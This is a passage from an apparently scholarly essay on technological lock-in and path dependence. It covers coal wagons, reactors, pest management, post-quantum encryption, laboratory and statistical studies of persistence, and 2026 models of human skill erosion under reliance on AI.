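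Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, examined what the system cost before 1939 and why attempts to modernise it failed. According to Puffert's summary, Scott estimated that replacing the small wagons and their associated infrastructure with larger, modern wagons controlled by the railways would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and yielded a social rate of return, which counts gains and losses to everyone, of about 24 per cent.

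A railway considering the same investment would have expected a much lower return. Suppose it spends £100 on new wagons and sidings and saves £24 a year. If it must also pay £100 to the owners of the wagons it scraps, its annual return falls from 24 to 12 per cent. The second £100 costs the country nothing, since the owners receive what the railway pays, but it may stop the project. The railways also faced a coordination problem. They would save little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old wagons, because until then their system would have to handle both sizes.

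In *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (1997), Van Vleck defended the small wagon because it let coal merchants receive small loads at nearby stations, which reduced their need for storage and expensive road haulage. On this view, larger wagons would have saved the railways money but raised costs elsewhere. Scott replied with evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries and that many of the wagons were in poor condition, with antiquated brakes and lubrication.

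Van Vleck also estimated a smaller gain from scrapping the wagons than Scott did, largely by assuming that their ownership and regulation would stay the same, whereas Scott allowed both to change. Van Vleck's assumption is reasonable for estimating what the railways could have done under existing law, but Scott's estimate is the better guide to what the law and the scattered ownership were costing the country.

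Parliament could have ended the lock-in by changing the owners' rights or buying them out, but the small wagons lasted until the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Puffert says a remedy then followed quickly. This fits Scott's explanation well, although nationalisation changed so much at once that we cannot tell from it which of the old obstacles mattered most.

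Puffert thinks the coal wagon case may be an example of third-degree path dependence, the remediable inefficiency that Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had documented. He is not certain, because Scott did not estimate the cost of the necessary change in the law. That cost can't be inferred from nationalisation either, since Parliament had much larger reasons for it than coal wagons. But a return of 24 per cent could still cover a substantial legislative cost, and this is the strongest candidate among the historical cases.

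### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development. Engineers had adapted the design from nuclear submarines, where the reactor has to fit inside a hull. Compactness matters much less to a power company.

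The Cold War then shortened the search for the best civilian design. According to Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, governments put the political aim of quickly demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear technology ahead of finding the most efficient reactor. After that, engineers learned from each light-water plant they built, which made the next one a safer choice than a design with less experience behind it.

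According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The magazine agrees with Cowan that light water was not an obvious choice over gas-cooled or heavy-water designs, and that largely non-technical factors decided the choice.

It is much less certain that the world got an inferior reactor. Cowan wrote that light water "is considered inferior", and gave scientific and engineering reasons why other designs might have been better with equal development. Nobody developed them that far, so the evidence needed for the comparison is missing, as it is for Arthur's comparison of petrol and steam cars. Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors have operating records, but these reflect how much engineers have worked on each design as well as how good the basic idea is. Better performance from a less developed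 design would be strong evidence in its favour, but worse performance would prove little.

A power station, unlike a railway, can use a different design from its neighbours. A government or large power company could therefore have switched away from light water reactors on its own, if it was willing to pay for the expensive early plants from which later builders would learn. Economists cannot say how much this would have cost, because it depends on how quickly the alternative would have improved. Light water reactors still dominate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that their dominance is even greater by capacity than by number of reactors, and that plants under construction since the Chernobyl accident have reinforced it.

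Arthur's models suggest that a government could prevent lock-in to an inferior technology by supporting the slower-starting one at the outset. Here governments played the leading role at the outset, but they wanted speed, so the case gives little reason to trust government foresight.

### Pest control

A farmer can fight insects by spraying on a fixed timetable or by using integrated pest management (IPM). An IPM farmer rotates crops, monitors the pests and relies partly on other insects to eat them. The farmer also accepts damage that would cost more to prevent than the lost crop is worth. In *Sprayed to Death* (1996), Cowan and Gunby used the theory of increasing returns to explain why farmers still relied mainly on chemicals.

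A farmer who stops spraying will still lose many useful insects, because pesticides drift over from neighbouring fields and the insects wander into those fields and die. Integrated pest management (IPM) therefore works best when all the farms in an area use it.

Suppose ten farms share a valley, and spraying is worth 10 to each of them. Integrated pest management (IPM) is worth 4 to a farmer who tries it alone, plus 1 for each neighbour who also uses it. If everyone sprays, a farmer who switches alone drops from 10 to 4, so nobody switches. If all ten switch, each gets 13. Eight switching together is enough, because each of them gets 11 and the other two will want to follow. If only five switch, each gets 8 and will probably go back to spraying.

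Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, call the necessary number of adopters a critical mass. In the valley, the total gain from switching is 30, and a few energetic farmers might well organise the move for less than that. But useful insects and drifting chemicals often cross far more than ten farms. Puffert reports that the cost of persuading everyone often prevents a change when the area is large.

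Past research also gives chemicals an advantage. Wolff and Recke cite an estimate that developers had spent about five times as much on chemical control as on biological control. Much of the research for IPM has to be specific to a crop and a region, so farmers elsewhere can't always use the results. But more than 25 countries successfully introduced a small parasite, *Aphelinus mali*, after researchers in the United States and Canada found that it controls the woolly apple aphid.

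Ownership makes the problem worse, because a chemical company can recover through sales what it spends promoting its pesticides, whereas many IPM methods are knowledge that anyone can use once somebody has produced it. So nobody can pay the first eight farmers in the valley and charge the rest later, as Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy requires.

Wolff and Recke assumed that chemical control was inferior and did not try to prove it. Some independent evidence comes from the global report of the IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science. It describes work in Asia by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which found that pesticides could themselves cause pest outbreaks and contribute to crop failures, and that using less of them could make yields higher and more stable. These results make a good case for change on the farms concerned, but they do not establish that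 integrated pest management (IPM) is better for every crop.

Puffert says that new pests, and pests that become resistant to pesticides, have sometimes upset the local dominance of spraying or IPM. If resistance reduces the value of spraying in the valley from 10 to 3, a farmer does better with IPM even if no one else uses it, and each farmer who switches makes IPM more attractive to the next. A new pest with no local predators could push farmers back to spraying.

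Governments can also act before a crisis. The IAASTD reports that the FAO's work led to measures including bans on selected pesticides, the removal of pesticide subsidies and training in the fields. It adds that without public support, farmers usually bear the early costs and risks of converting, although much of the benefit goes to others.

### The unfinished move to new encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated set up a secret channel and check each other's identity. It depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used methods, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued standards for replacements based on different mathematics. The two main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret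 keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

Both ends of a connection have to use the same encryption method. A bank that accepted only new methods would turn away every customer whose phone supported only old ones. Software can reduce this problem by supporting both and using the new method whenever the other end supports it too. Adding new methods is therefore much easier than dropping old ones, which an organisation can do safely only when nothing important still needs them.

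Some of the delay is due to old equipment still in use, and would end as owners replaced it. But many organisations are still buying machines that they will keep for years, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some of these machines may be impossible to secure later. The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it one day, so the harm from a slow migration may come years later and may fall on people who had no say in the timetable.

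US federal agencies long had a 2035 deadline for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline forward to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Google set itself a target of 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies also disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon,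 called on organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". British officials confirmed the discoveries and also saw no immediate threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, and they do not affect NIST's new standards. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

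If they succeed, they will have shown that much of the old timetable reflected priorities. But these two companies are young and wealthy, so they are not typical. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the change will be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure, who may lack the money and staff to move quickly. Governments can help end this lock-in through purchasing rules and deadlines, and the eight companies can help through the phones, browsers and cloud services they supply. The costs include staff time, testing and the early replacement of equipment that nobody can update.

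The replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, could become locked in too. Otto connected the NSA's warning with a different set of results from Anthropic, about the mathematics behind these standards. Anthropic says the two discoveries are unrelated. The results on the new standards do not break them in practice, but they left the company "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. Otto's main advice from the episode is to aim for agility, which means knowing where each algorithm is used and being able to replace it without disrupting everything else. Agility weakens the technical interrelatedness that makes switching difficult, so it is useful whichever algorithm needs replacing next.

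### How lock-ins end, and why these cases are stronger

Some of these lock-ins ended when fewer people had to agree to a change. North American railways grew into larger systems, and the British state took over both the coal mines and the railways that served them. In other cases, keeping the old technology became a worse option. Farmers' pesticides stopped working, and some organisations' encryption has turned out to be weaker than they thought.

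A disaster can also destroy the investment that keeps people locked in. Wolff and Recke describe a 1983 bush fire in Ghana that destroyed cocoa plantations. Before the fire, farmers had good reason to keep the trees they had already paid for. Replanting had high upfront costs, so many of them grew vegetables instead, which brought in money sooner. The fire removed cocoa's advantage of already being planted, though it did not make cocoa a worse crop.

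Railways, reactors, pesticides and encryption standards are better examples of harmful lock-in than the keyboard or the video recorder, partly because the losses are larger or easier to trace. Modest estimates put QWERTY between 2 and 10 per cent behind its rivals, and VHS may not have been inferior. Scott estimates a 56 per cent saving in operating costs for coal wagons. These percentages measure different things, but a flaw in one experiment is unlikely to explain away a saving of more than half. It is also easier to see why nobody switched alone, since a train cannot run on track of another gauge.

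The infrastructure cases also help answer the objection that people stay with an old technology because they like it. Few typists changed keyboard layouts once computers made it free to do so. But when the British state changed the ownership of coal wagons, the old system soon gave way, as one would expect if the collieries' rights rather than its merits had kept it in place.

The history of reactors is weak evidence that the dominant design was inferior, because the alternatives never had an equal chance. The history of railway gauges is strong evidence that accidental choices can persist, but weak evidence that anyone could have corrected a mistake at the time. Historians also chose these cases because a technology had visibly become locked in, so the cases cannot show how often lock-in happens.

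These cases offer little support for the claim that lock-in is irreversible. Railways converted, farmers changed their methods, and the old coal wagons disappeared. But escape could take a very long time, and it usually needed an authority or an emergency. The coal wagons come closest to a loss of control, since people tried to modernise the system before 1939 and failed. Legal rights that benefited the wagons' owners stopped them, though Parliament had the power to change those rights.

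## Laboratory experiments and statistical studies

Historians usually choose which technology contests to study by how they ended, so their case studies can't show how common lock-in is. Suppose a thousand technologies have competed for markets since 1870, and historians have written about ten contests that a worse technology won. Those ten histories would be the same whether they covered every such contest or missed another four hundred. Estimating how often lock-in happens requires a list of contests chosen without regard to their outcomes.

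Sceptics face the same difficulty. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, found the "paucity of modern examples" striking, but without a systematic search, a short list of famous examples is weak evidence about the total number of cases.

Researchers also can't rerun the 1880s with a different typewriter in the lead, so they use two other methods. Some set up many small markets and see whether they all reach the same outcome. Others look for accidents that affected some towns or companies but not similar ones.

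### Sixty markets in a laboratory

Hossain and Morgan tested whether a head start could trap people on a worse platform. Their participants, in Hong Kong, played in groups of four with two people of each of two types, much like two buyers and two sellers choosing between two marketplaces. Each participant gained from meeting people of the other type and lost a little from sharing a platform with the rival of their own type. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In one version of the game, these were the points per period after access fees:

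| Where the four participants are | Points for each |
|---|---|
| All on the worse platform | 7 |
| One alone on the better platform | 1 for that person |
| One of each type on each platform | 7 on the better, 5 on the worse |
| All on the better platform | 9 |

A group on the worse platform is locked in because anyone who leaves alone drops from 7 points to 1, even though all four members would get 9 if they moved together.

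Each market lasted 15 periods. For the first five, participants could use only one platform, which in most markets was the worse one. Then the other platform opened, and participants chose between the two in each of the remaining ten periods. Eighty participants in four sessions played 60 of these markets, and every market tipped to the better platform. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, reports that a better platform that arrived late and cost more took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market. A worse platform that arrived late drew some people away, but only for two periods.

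Hossain and Morgan concluded that QWERTY-like outcomes are a danger mainly "in the minds of theorists" and much less in real markets. The economist Tyler Cowen took the result as a reason to abandon David's theory.

The experiment is good evidence against a simple version of that theory, in which a head start is enough to make people expect the leader to win. But the payoffs made it easy to leave the worse platform. One participant of each type could move to the better platform together and still earn 7. The two left behind dropped to 5, and could raise everyone's payoff to 9 by following. Half the market is also much more likely to switch at the same time by chance when it consists of two people than when it consists of half a million typists.

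Participants also risked little by experimenting. A participant who moved alone lost 6 points in one period. If the others followed in the next, that person gained 2 points in each of the nine remaining periods, or 18 in all. Participants had nothing to relearn and no equipment to scrap. They knew the payoffs, so they could work out which platform was better before either had won. Arrow and Puffert expected lock-in mainly where people lack that knowledge.

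Bozzo (2009) objected in an economics blog post that the experiment left out the two features that drive Arthur's model. The payoffs did not grow with the total number of past adoptions, and the same four people chose in every period, so there was no random order of arrival. He is right on both points, but he went too far in calling the game essentially one of constant returns, since a participant's payoff depended heavily on what the others chose. The experiment tested David's idea about expectations but not Arthur's idea about accumulated small events.

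### How one changed payoff broke coordination

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs, they replicated the earlier result. In the last of three rounds, students chose the better platform between 93 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the session.

Heggedal and Helland then changed only one payoff, raising it from 8 points to 19 after fees. Participants earned it if they stayed on the worse platform with both people of the other type while the rival of their own type was elsewhere. Staying was already the best choice in that situation, so by standard theory the change should have made no difference. Yet when the worse platform had the head start, the better one's share stayed below 30 per cent for the last ten periods. The participants' choices fitted a simple learning rule, under which people repeat choices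 that have earned them a lot of points before.

The head start now mattered as well. In the last round of the altered game, the better platform averaged 51 per cent of choices in groups where it had opened first and 24 per cent in groups where the worse one had. Heggedal and Helland estimated that a head start for the worse platform made participants 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one in the altered games. With the original payoffs, the estimate was 9 points, though less certain.

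However, these groups did not settle on any platform, including the worse one. In the last round, 27 per cent of participants changed platform from one period to the next, against 4 per cent with the original payoffs. The experiment refutes the idea that a market can always find its way to the better option, but it did not produce stable lock-in to a worse one, as is claimed for QWERTY.

Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017), in *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, had buyers and sellers choose between an existing payment method and a new one. The group as a whole did best if everyone used the new method, but sellers had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. Either method could prevail, depending on the size of the fee and on what buyers and sellers did. When the fee was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse the new method. A fee charged only to sellers could therefore keep the whole group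 on the worse method.

### Eight histories of the same songs

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported a much larger experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

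The experimenters randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only the download counts from their own. Each world was a separate history of the same market, so any large differences between them had to come from the order of events and from people's influence on one another.

A song's market share varied more between the worlds than between random halves of the group that chose without seeing the counts. Seeing the counts also increased the market share of popular songs and reduced that of unpopular ones. Both effects were larger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them randomly in a grid.

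A song's quality still affected its success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the song's popularity among people who chose without seeing download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If technology markets work in the same way, very bad winners will be rare and slightly inferior ones common, which roughly fits the estimates for QWERTY.

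The experiment also shows how case studies can mislead. The more people in one world knew about others' choices, the more they appeared to agree, so a hit would seem inevitable in hindsight. A historian in that world could easily attribute the song's success to its merits, and would have no way of knowing that a different song had won in another world.

The listeners were not locked in to a song, because downloading it did not prevent them from downloading another, and nobody gained from having the same music as other people. They had to spend time on a song to find out whether they liked it, so the download counts were a useful shortcut, much as existing users were for the managers in the urn model. Hossain and Morgan's participants could calculate which platform was better from a table. This difference in information probably explains more of the disagreement between the two experiments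 than the size of the groups does.

A more recent experiment used AI models instead of people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired copies of a language model at random and rewarded them for picking the same name from a list. Each copy had a record only of its own recent encounters, yet whole groups settled on a shared name. A minority that stuck to a different name could get the rest to adopt it, although the size of the minority needed varied widely between models. No name was better than another, so the groups could not get stuck on a bad one. But the experiment shows that a committed group can overturn a convention even when no member would gain by abandoning it alone.

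### Towns that outlived their rapids

Laboratory markets last about an hour, but *Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies persistence over centuries. It examines towns along the fall line, where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop from the hilly Piedmont to the coastal plain. Rapids there stopped ocean-going ships, so traders unloaded their goods and carried them past the obstacle, a practice known as portage. Towns grew up at these portage sites. Canals and railways made the stop unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but many of the towns, including Richmond, Virginia, are still there.

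Bleakley and Lin counted every point where a river crosses the fall line as a portage site, whether or not they could confirm that anyone had traded there. This avoids selecting cases by their outcome, because a site where no town survived counts as much as Richmond does. They then compared places within 15 miles of a crossing with other places in the same river's watershed, controlling separately for proximity to a river and to the fall line. The sample covered 53 watersheds and more than 21,000 census tracts.

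They report that places near a portage site are 50 to 110 per cent denser today, depending on whether they measured lights at night or the population of census tracts. These figures are differences in logarithms, so the true gaps are larger, at about 1.7 times as much light and three times as many people per square mile.

Several details support the explanation. A site with a larger area of land upstream would once have had more trade, and a 10 per cent larger area is associated with about 4 per cent higher population density today. Augusta, Georgia, which has a large watershed upstream, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which has a small one, although Louisville was briefly the state capital. The Mississippi also crosses the fall line, but its flow is so great that no rapids form there, and no city grew at the crossing.

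Bleakley and Lin found little sign that these towns survived only because their old buildings were too valuable to abandon, which Puffert would consider a trivial kind of persistence. Only a small fraction of today's housing dates from before portage became obsolete, and the fraction is smaller at the portage sites than elsewhere in the sample. They think it more likely that people and businesses want to be near one another and use existing towns as a guide to where to locate.

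The study is among the best evidence that an early advantage can have effects long after it has disappeared. But it gives no evidence that anyone is worse off as a result. Many similar sites could have supported a city, and Richmond may be as good a location as any of them.

### Bombed cities and a moved airport

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They studied how 303 Japanese cities recovered from the Second World War. American bombers attacked 66 cities and destroyed about half the built-up area of a typical one, but left roughly 80 per cent of the cities in the sample virtually untouched. If city sizes depend on accumulated accidents, such destruction should have had lasting effects.

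Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960, and used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the effect of the bombing. A coefficient of 0 would mean that bombed cities never recovered relative to other cities, and −1 that they recovered fully. The estimate was −1.048. After they controlled for prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so recovery took up to 20 years. Even Hiroshima, where by their data the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the population, returned to its earlier growth trend. In a follow-up study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, they found that a city typically recovered even the specific industries it had before.

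They concluded that the lasting features of a place, such as a river, a coast or flat land, largely determine which areas are densely settled. On that view, a city returns to its old size because only one size suits its location.

But we would also expect recovery under lock-in. A marble knocked part of the way up the side of a valley rolls back down, even if there is another valley beyond the ridge. Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007), in *History and Industry Location*, suggested that even wartime bombing may have been too small a shock to cause a lasting change. Roads and some buildings survived, people still owned their land, and they chose where to live and invest based on what they expected in the future. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of neighbourhoods within Hiroshima, lends some support to this. It found that the destroyed centre regained its place within five years,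 and attributed the recovery to increasing returns, in the form of strong advantages from being near other people and jobs.

The results for other countries are mixed. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that West German cities recovered much as Japanese cities did, while East German cities followed a different pattern.

The Japanese and American studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both cases the cities stayed where they were, and the disagreement is about why. Bombing in Japan destroyed buildings but left natural advantages in place, so those advantages could explain why the cities stayed. Bleakley and Lin's American evidence is better suited to settling the question, because railways left the towns standing but removed a natural advantage, which could then no longer keep them in place.

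Redding and colleagues studied the division of Germany because it was a shock large enough to move the country's air hub and was later reversed. In 1937 Berlin handled 30.8 per cent of Germany's air passengers and Frankfurt 9.5 per cent. After the war, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, and by 1988 its share of West German traffic was 8.4 per cent, against 36.5 per cent for Frankfurt. After reunification in 1990, Berlin's share drifted slightly downwards and Frankfurt's rose a little, whereas Berlin should have begun to recover if geography and population alone determined the hub's location.

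This pattern is called hysteresis: restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. Reunification only partly restored the old conditions, so Redding and colleagues checked whether Frankfurt had become the better site. In the other European countries they examined, the largest city had the main airport both before the war and at the time of the study, so Germany was an exception. Frankfurt's position relative to destinations around the world could not explain its lead, and neither could local demand, because the lead came entirely from passengers changing planes. They changed planes in Frankfurt because so many flights already went there.

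Redding and colleagues also estimated that moving the hub to another German city would change profits by only a small amount compared with the cost of building a new hub. So the hub stayed where a historical accident had put it, but keeping it there may be the right decision. The study also covers only one airport, chosen because its history made it a good test.

### Car patents and the quality of leading products

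Path dependence can also affect what companies invent. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) collected several decades of car-industry patents from 80 countries. They separated "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, from "clean" ones, for technologies such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. Companies tended to keep inventing the kind of technology they had invented before, and also the kind that other inventors around them had invented. Aghion and colleagues measured this second influence by combining each country's stock of patents with the locations of a company's inventors before the study period.

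A company may keep patenting engines simply because its engineers have always been good at engines, and this is hard to distinguish from its earlier patents leading to later ones. If earlier patents do have this effect, it resembles the learning in Arthur's model, with research in place of adoption.

Companies could still change direction. When fuel prices, including tax, were higher, they produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. *Green Innovation* (Hémous, 2024), a lecture by one of the study's authors, gives an elasticity of about −0.8 for purely dirty patents, so a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price goes with about 8 per cent fewer of them. Patents for more efficient combustion engines showed no clear change. Aghion and colleagues also simulated how much carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

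None of these studies shows how often the best product loses. *Does Quality Win?* (2009), by Tellis, Yin and Niraj, comes closest, examining 19 categories of high-technology products. It found that quality and network effects both influenced market share, but quality influenced it more. Market leadership changed often, and these changes closely followed changes in which product was best. Network effects strengthened the advantage of quality, because the users a better product gained attracted more users.

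This result counts against the view that network effects normally lead to lock-in to inferior products. It fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about ownership, because these products had sellers who could improve and promote them. Buyers in such markets also tend to replace their products within a few years. The result may not hold for pesticides or railway tracks, where equipment lasts longer or nobody owns the alternative. Grabicki and Weghake (2016) replied to Hossain and Morgan in *Why the QWERTY phenomenon is not just in the theorists’ minds* with examples of inferior market leaders from several industries, but they expected the harm to be temporary as long as innovators could introduce new business models.

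### What the methods can measure

The studies differ in which of the claims about lock-in they can test.

| Study | Persistence | Inferiority | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Morgan | Over ten periods of free choice | Yes, from the payoffs | Only where leaving is cheap |
| Salganik and colleagues | Within each world | Yes, from choices made alone | No |
| Bleakley and Lin | Over more than a century | No | No |
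| Davis and Weinstein | After a temporary shock | No | No |
| Redding and colleagues | After a shock and its partial reversal | Roughly, from estimated profits | Partly, for one airport |
| Aghion and colleagues | In companies' research | No | Partly, from the response to fuel prices |
| Tellis and colleagues | In market leadership | Yes, for 19 product categories | Only for products that buyers soon replace |

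The studies agree fairly well on when early leads persist. People quickly leave a worse option if they can see that it is worse and can switch easily, as in Hossain and Morgan's markets and probably in those that Tellis and colleagues studied. Early leads last longer when people rely on others' choices for information, or when much of an option's value comes from its existing users.

It is easiest to measure whether an option is inferior when the stakes are low. An experimenter can set the payoffs so that one option is better, but nobody can observe how productive Virginia would be if its capital were somewhere else. Statistical studies of large and expensive systems therefore provide strong evidence of persistence but almost no evidence about whether people would be better off with something different.

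Irreversibility is the least studied of the three. Nobody in the portage towns was trying to move their town, and the car companies were responding to prices and had no common plan to give up petrol.

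## Models of reliance on AI that becomes hard to reverse

Several models published in 2026 directly address whether people who have come to rely on AI would go back to working without it if AI became less useful or more expensive. Arthur's technologies improve as people adopt them, whereas the main mechanism in most of these models is that users get worse at working without AI, while AI itself stays the same. In both cases the leading option pulls further ahead of its rival.

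The randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provide some evidence that AI users lose skill. The models assume such losses and project how they would affect a whole population over time.

### Practice, reliance and imitation

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a group of people who all do the same kind of task, either alone or with AI.

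| How a person works | Payoff | Rate of change of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | s | g(1 − s) |
| With AI | b − cx | −ks |

Here s is a person's skill at working without AI, from 0 for none to 1 for an expert, b is the benefit of AI, and x is the share of people who use it. The term cx stands for crowding, the loss of value when many people produce similar work with the same tools. Skill grows with practice at a rate g and erodes with reliance on AI at a rate k.

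In the standard case, both rates are 0.2 per unit of time. A unit is roughly a week if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week. A person with no skill who works alone reaches a skill level of 0.18 after one week and 0.63 after five. An expert who relies on AI for five weeks drops to 0.37.

When people reconsider, they look at a randomly chosen colleague and are more likely to copy one who earns more than they do. For example, an AI user earning 0.6 who looks at an expert earning 1 copies the expert with probability 0.66. But copying doesn't give the AI user the expert's skill, so they now earn only what their own skill is worth, which may be almost nothing.

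### Why returning is harder than adopting

Suppose there is no crowding and everybody is an expert who earns 1. A lone AI user earns b, so AI use spreads only if b is greater than 1.

Suppose everybody has relied on AI for so long that they have no skill left. Lambiotte calls someone who then stops using AI a holdout. A holdout's skill improves every week, but nearly every colleague they look at uses AI, so they are likely to go back to it. When the two ways of working are equally attractive, a holdout lasts two weeks on average, and two weeks of practice raises skill from 0 to only 0.33. Anyone the holdout converts also starts from zero.

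Lambiotte showed that the population returns to unaided work only if the skill of holdouts, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds the payoff from AI. In the standard case, this means b must be below 0.32. He checked the result by simulating 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. Their chance of bringing AI use below half disappeared as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts and a population of AI users are both stable, which produces hysteresis. If b rises from 0.6 to 1.1, the experts take up AI. If b then falls back to 0.6, they keep using it, even though each of them now earns 0.6 instead of the 1 they earned before. They would still use it if b fell to 0.4.

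The speed of relearning determines how far b has to fall before people return. If people relearn twice as fast, holdouts regain more skill before they give up, and the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of erosion does not affect the threshold, because a holdout starts from zero whether the skill took a month or a year to disappear.

A population tips into dependence more easily when skills erode faster. With b at 0.6 and skills that have adjusted to people's habits, the tipping point is 59 per cent AI users in the standard case and 48 per cent if skills erode twice as fast. Lambiotte therefore expects training for people who want to stop using AI to make a return possible at a higher b, and tools that keep their users mentally engaged to delay dependence.

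### A temporary advantage with lasting effects

When everyone in a population works the same way, people have no other way of working to copy. Lambiotte therefore added experimentation by having people choose at random in 2 per cent of their decisions. This narrowed the range in which both outcomes are stable to between 0.48 and 0.82.

He then started with a benefit of 0.6 and few AI users, temporarily raised the benefit to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30 per cent of them stayed with AI, and when it lasted 17 weeks, they all did. They were still mostly using AI 400 weeks later, even though the benefit was the same as at the start, when there were few users.

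The critical period is about 11 weeks if skills erode four times as fast as in the standard case, and 37 weeks if they erode a quarter as fast. No company sets prices in this model, but the result suggests why one might make the kind of introductory offer that Farrell and Klemperer described. In this case, the customers' own loss of skill would lock them in.

### Why it matters who still has the skill

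Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one example, 700 people in a population of 1,000 use AI, 600 of the 1,000 are experts, b is 0.6 and no choices are random. Lambiotte's results imply that everyone returns to working alone if all 300 non-users and 300 of the AI users are experts, but that everyone ends up using AI if only 90 non-users and 510 AI users are experts.

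The difference arises because people copy what they see. Colleagues can see a skilled non-user do good work without AI, but a skilled AI user earns the same as any other AI user, so colleagues can't tell what that person could do alone. The AI user's skill also erodes for as long as they use AI. Lambiotte estimated that a given amount of skill contributes about three times as much to a return to working without AI when a non-user has it as when an AI user does. A survey of average skill could therefore miss most of what determines whether a return is possible.

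### Crowding, inequality and originality

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) had published a closely related model a few weeks earlier in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, paying more attention to crowding, which works against lock-in. In Lambiotte's version, for example, setting c at 0.3 raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.62 and leaves the adoption threshold at 1. If crowding is strong enough, the two groups coexist and there is no hysteresis.

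The results also depend heavily on whether a model tracks each person's skill. When Frigerio and colleagues assumed that people working alone had only the population's average skill, both outcomes were stable for AI benefits between 0.325 and 0.925. When they tracked individual skill, with skills changing about as fast as habits, the range shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who keep working alone stay skilled while the average falls, so working alone remains attractive.

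This protection comes with inequality in skill. If people rarely change how they work, the population splits into experts and people with hardly any skill. Frigerio and colleagues compared populations that all had about 40 per cent AI users and an average skill of about 0.6. In one, most people were close to the average, and in another, most were near 0 or 1. The divided population is less prone to lock-in, but many of its members could not easily work without AI.

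More varied AI output can also make it harder for people to give up AI, because it removes the crowding that discourages AI use. In one example, more variety lowered the point at which people give up AI from 0.79 to 0.65 but hardly changed the point at which they adopt it. Frigerio and colleagues do not recommend making AI output more uniform, since variety is also valuable in itself.

### When adoption lowers quality

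Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, changed Arthur's equation so that widespread adoption can make a technology worse. The payoff from handing work to AI becomes

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the number of people who do so, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they require and r is the gain from working in the same way as each additional person. Quality may rise at first, but beyond a critical number of users it declines, as errors spread and people become less able to spot them.

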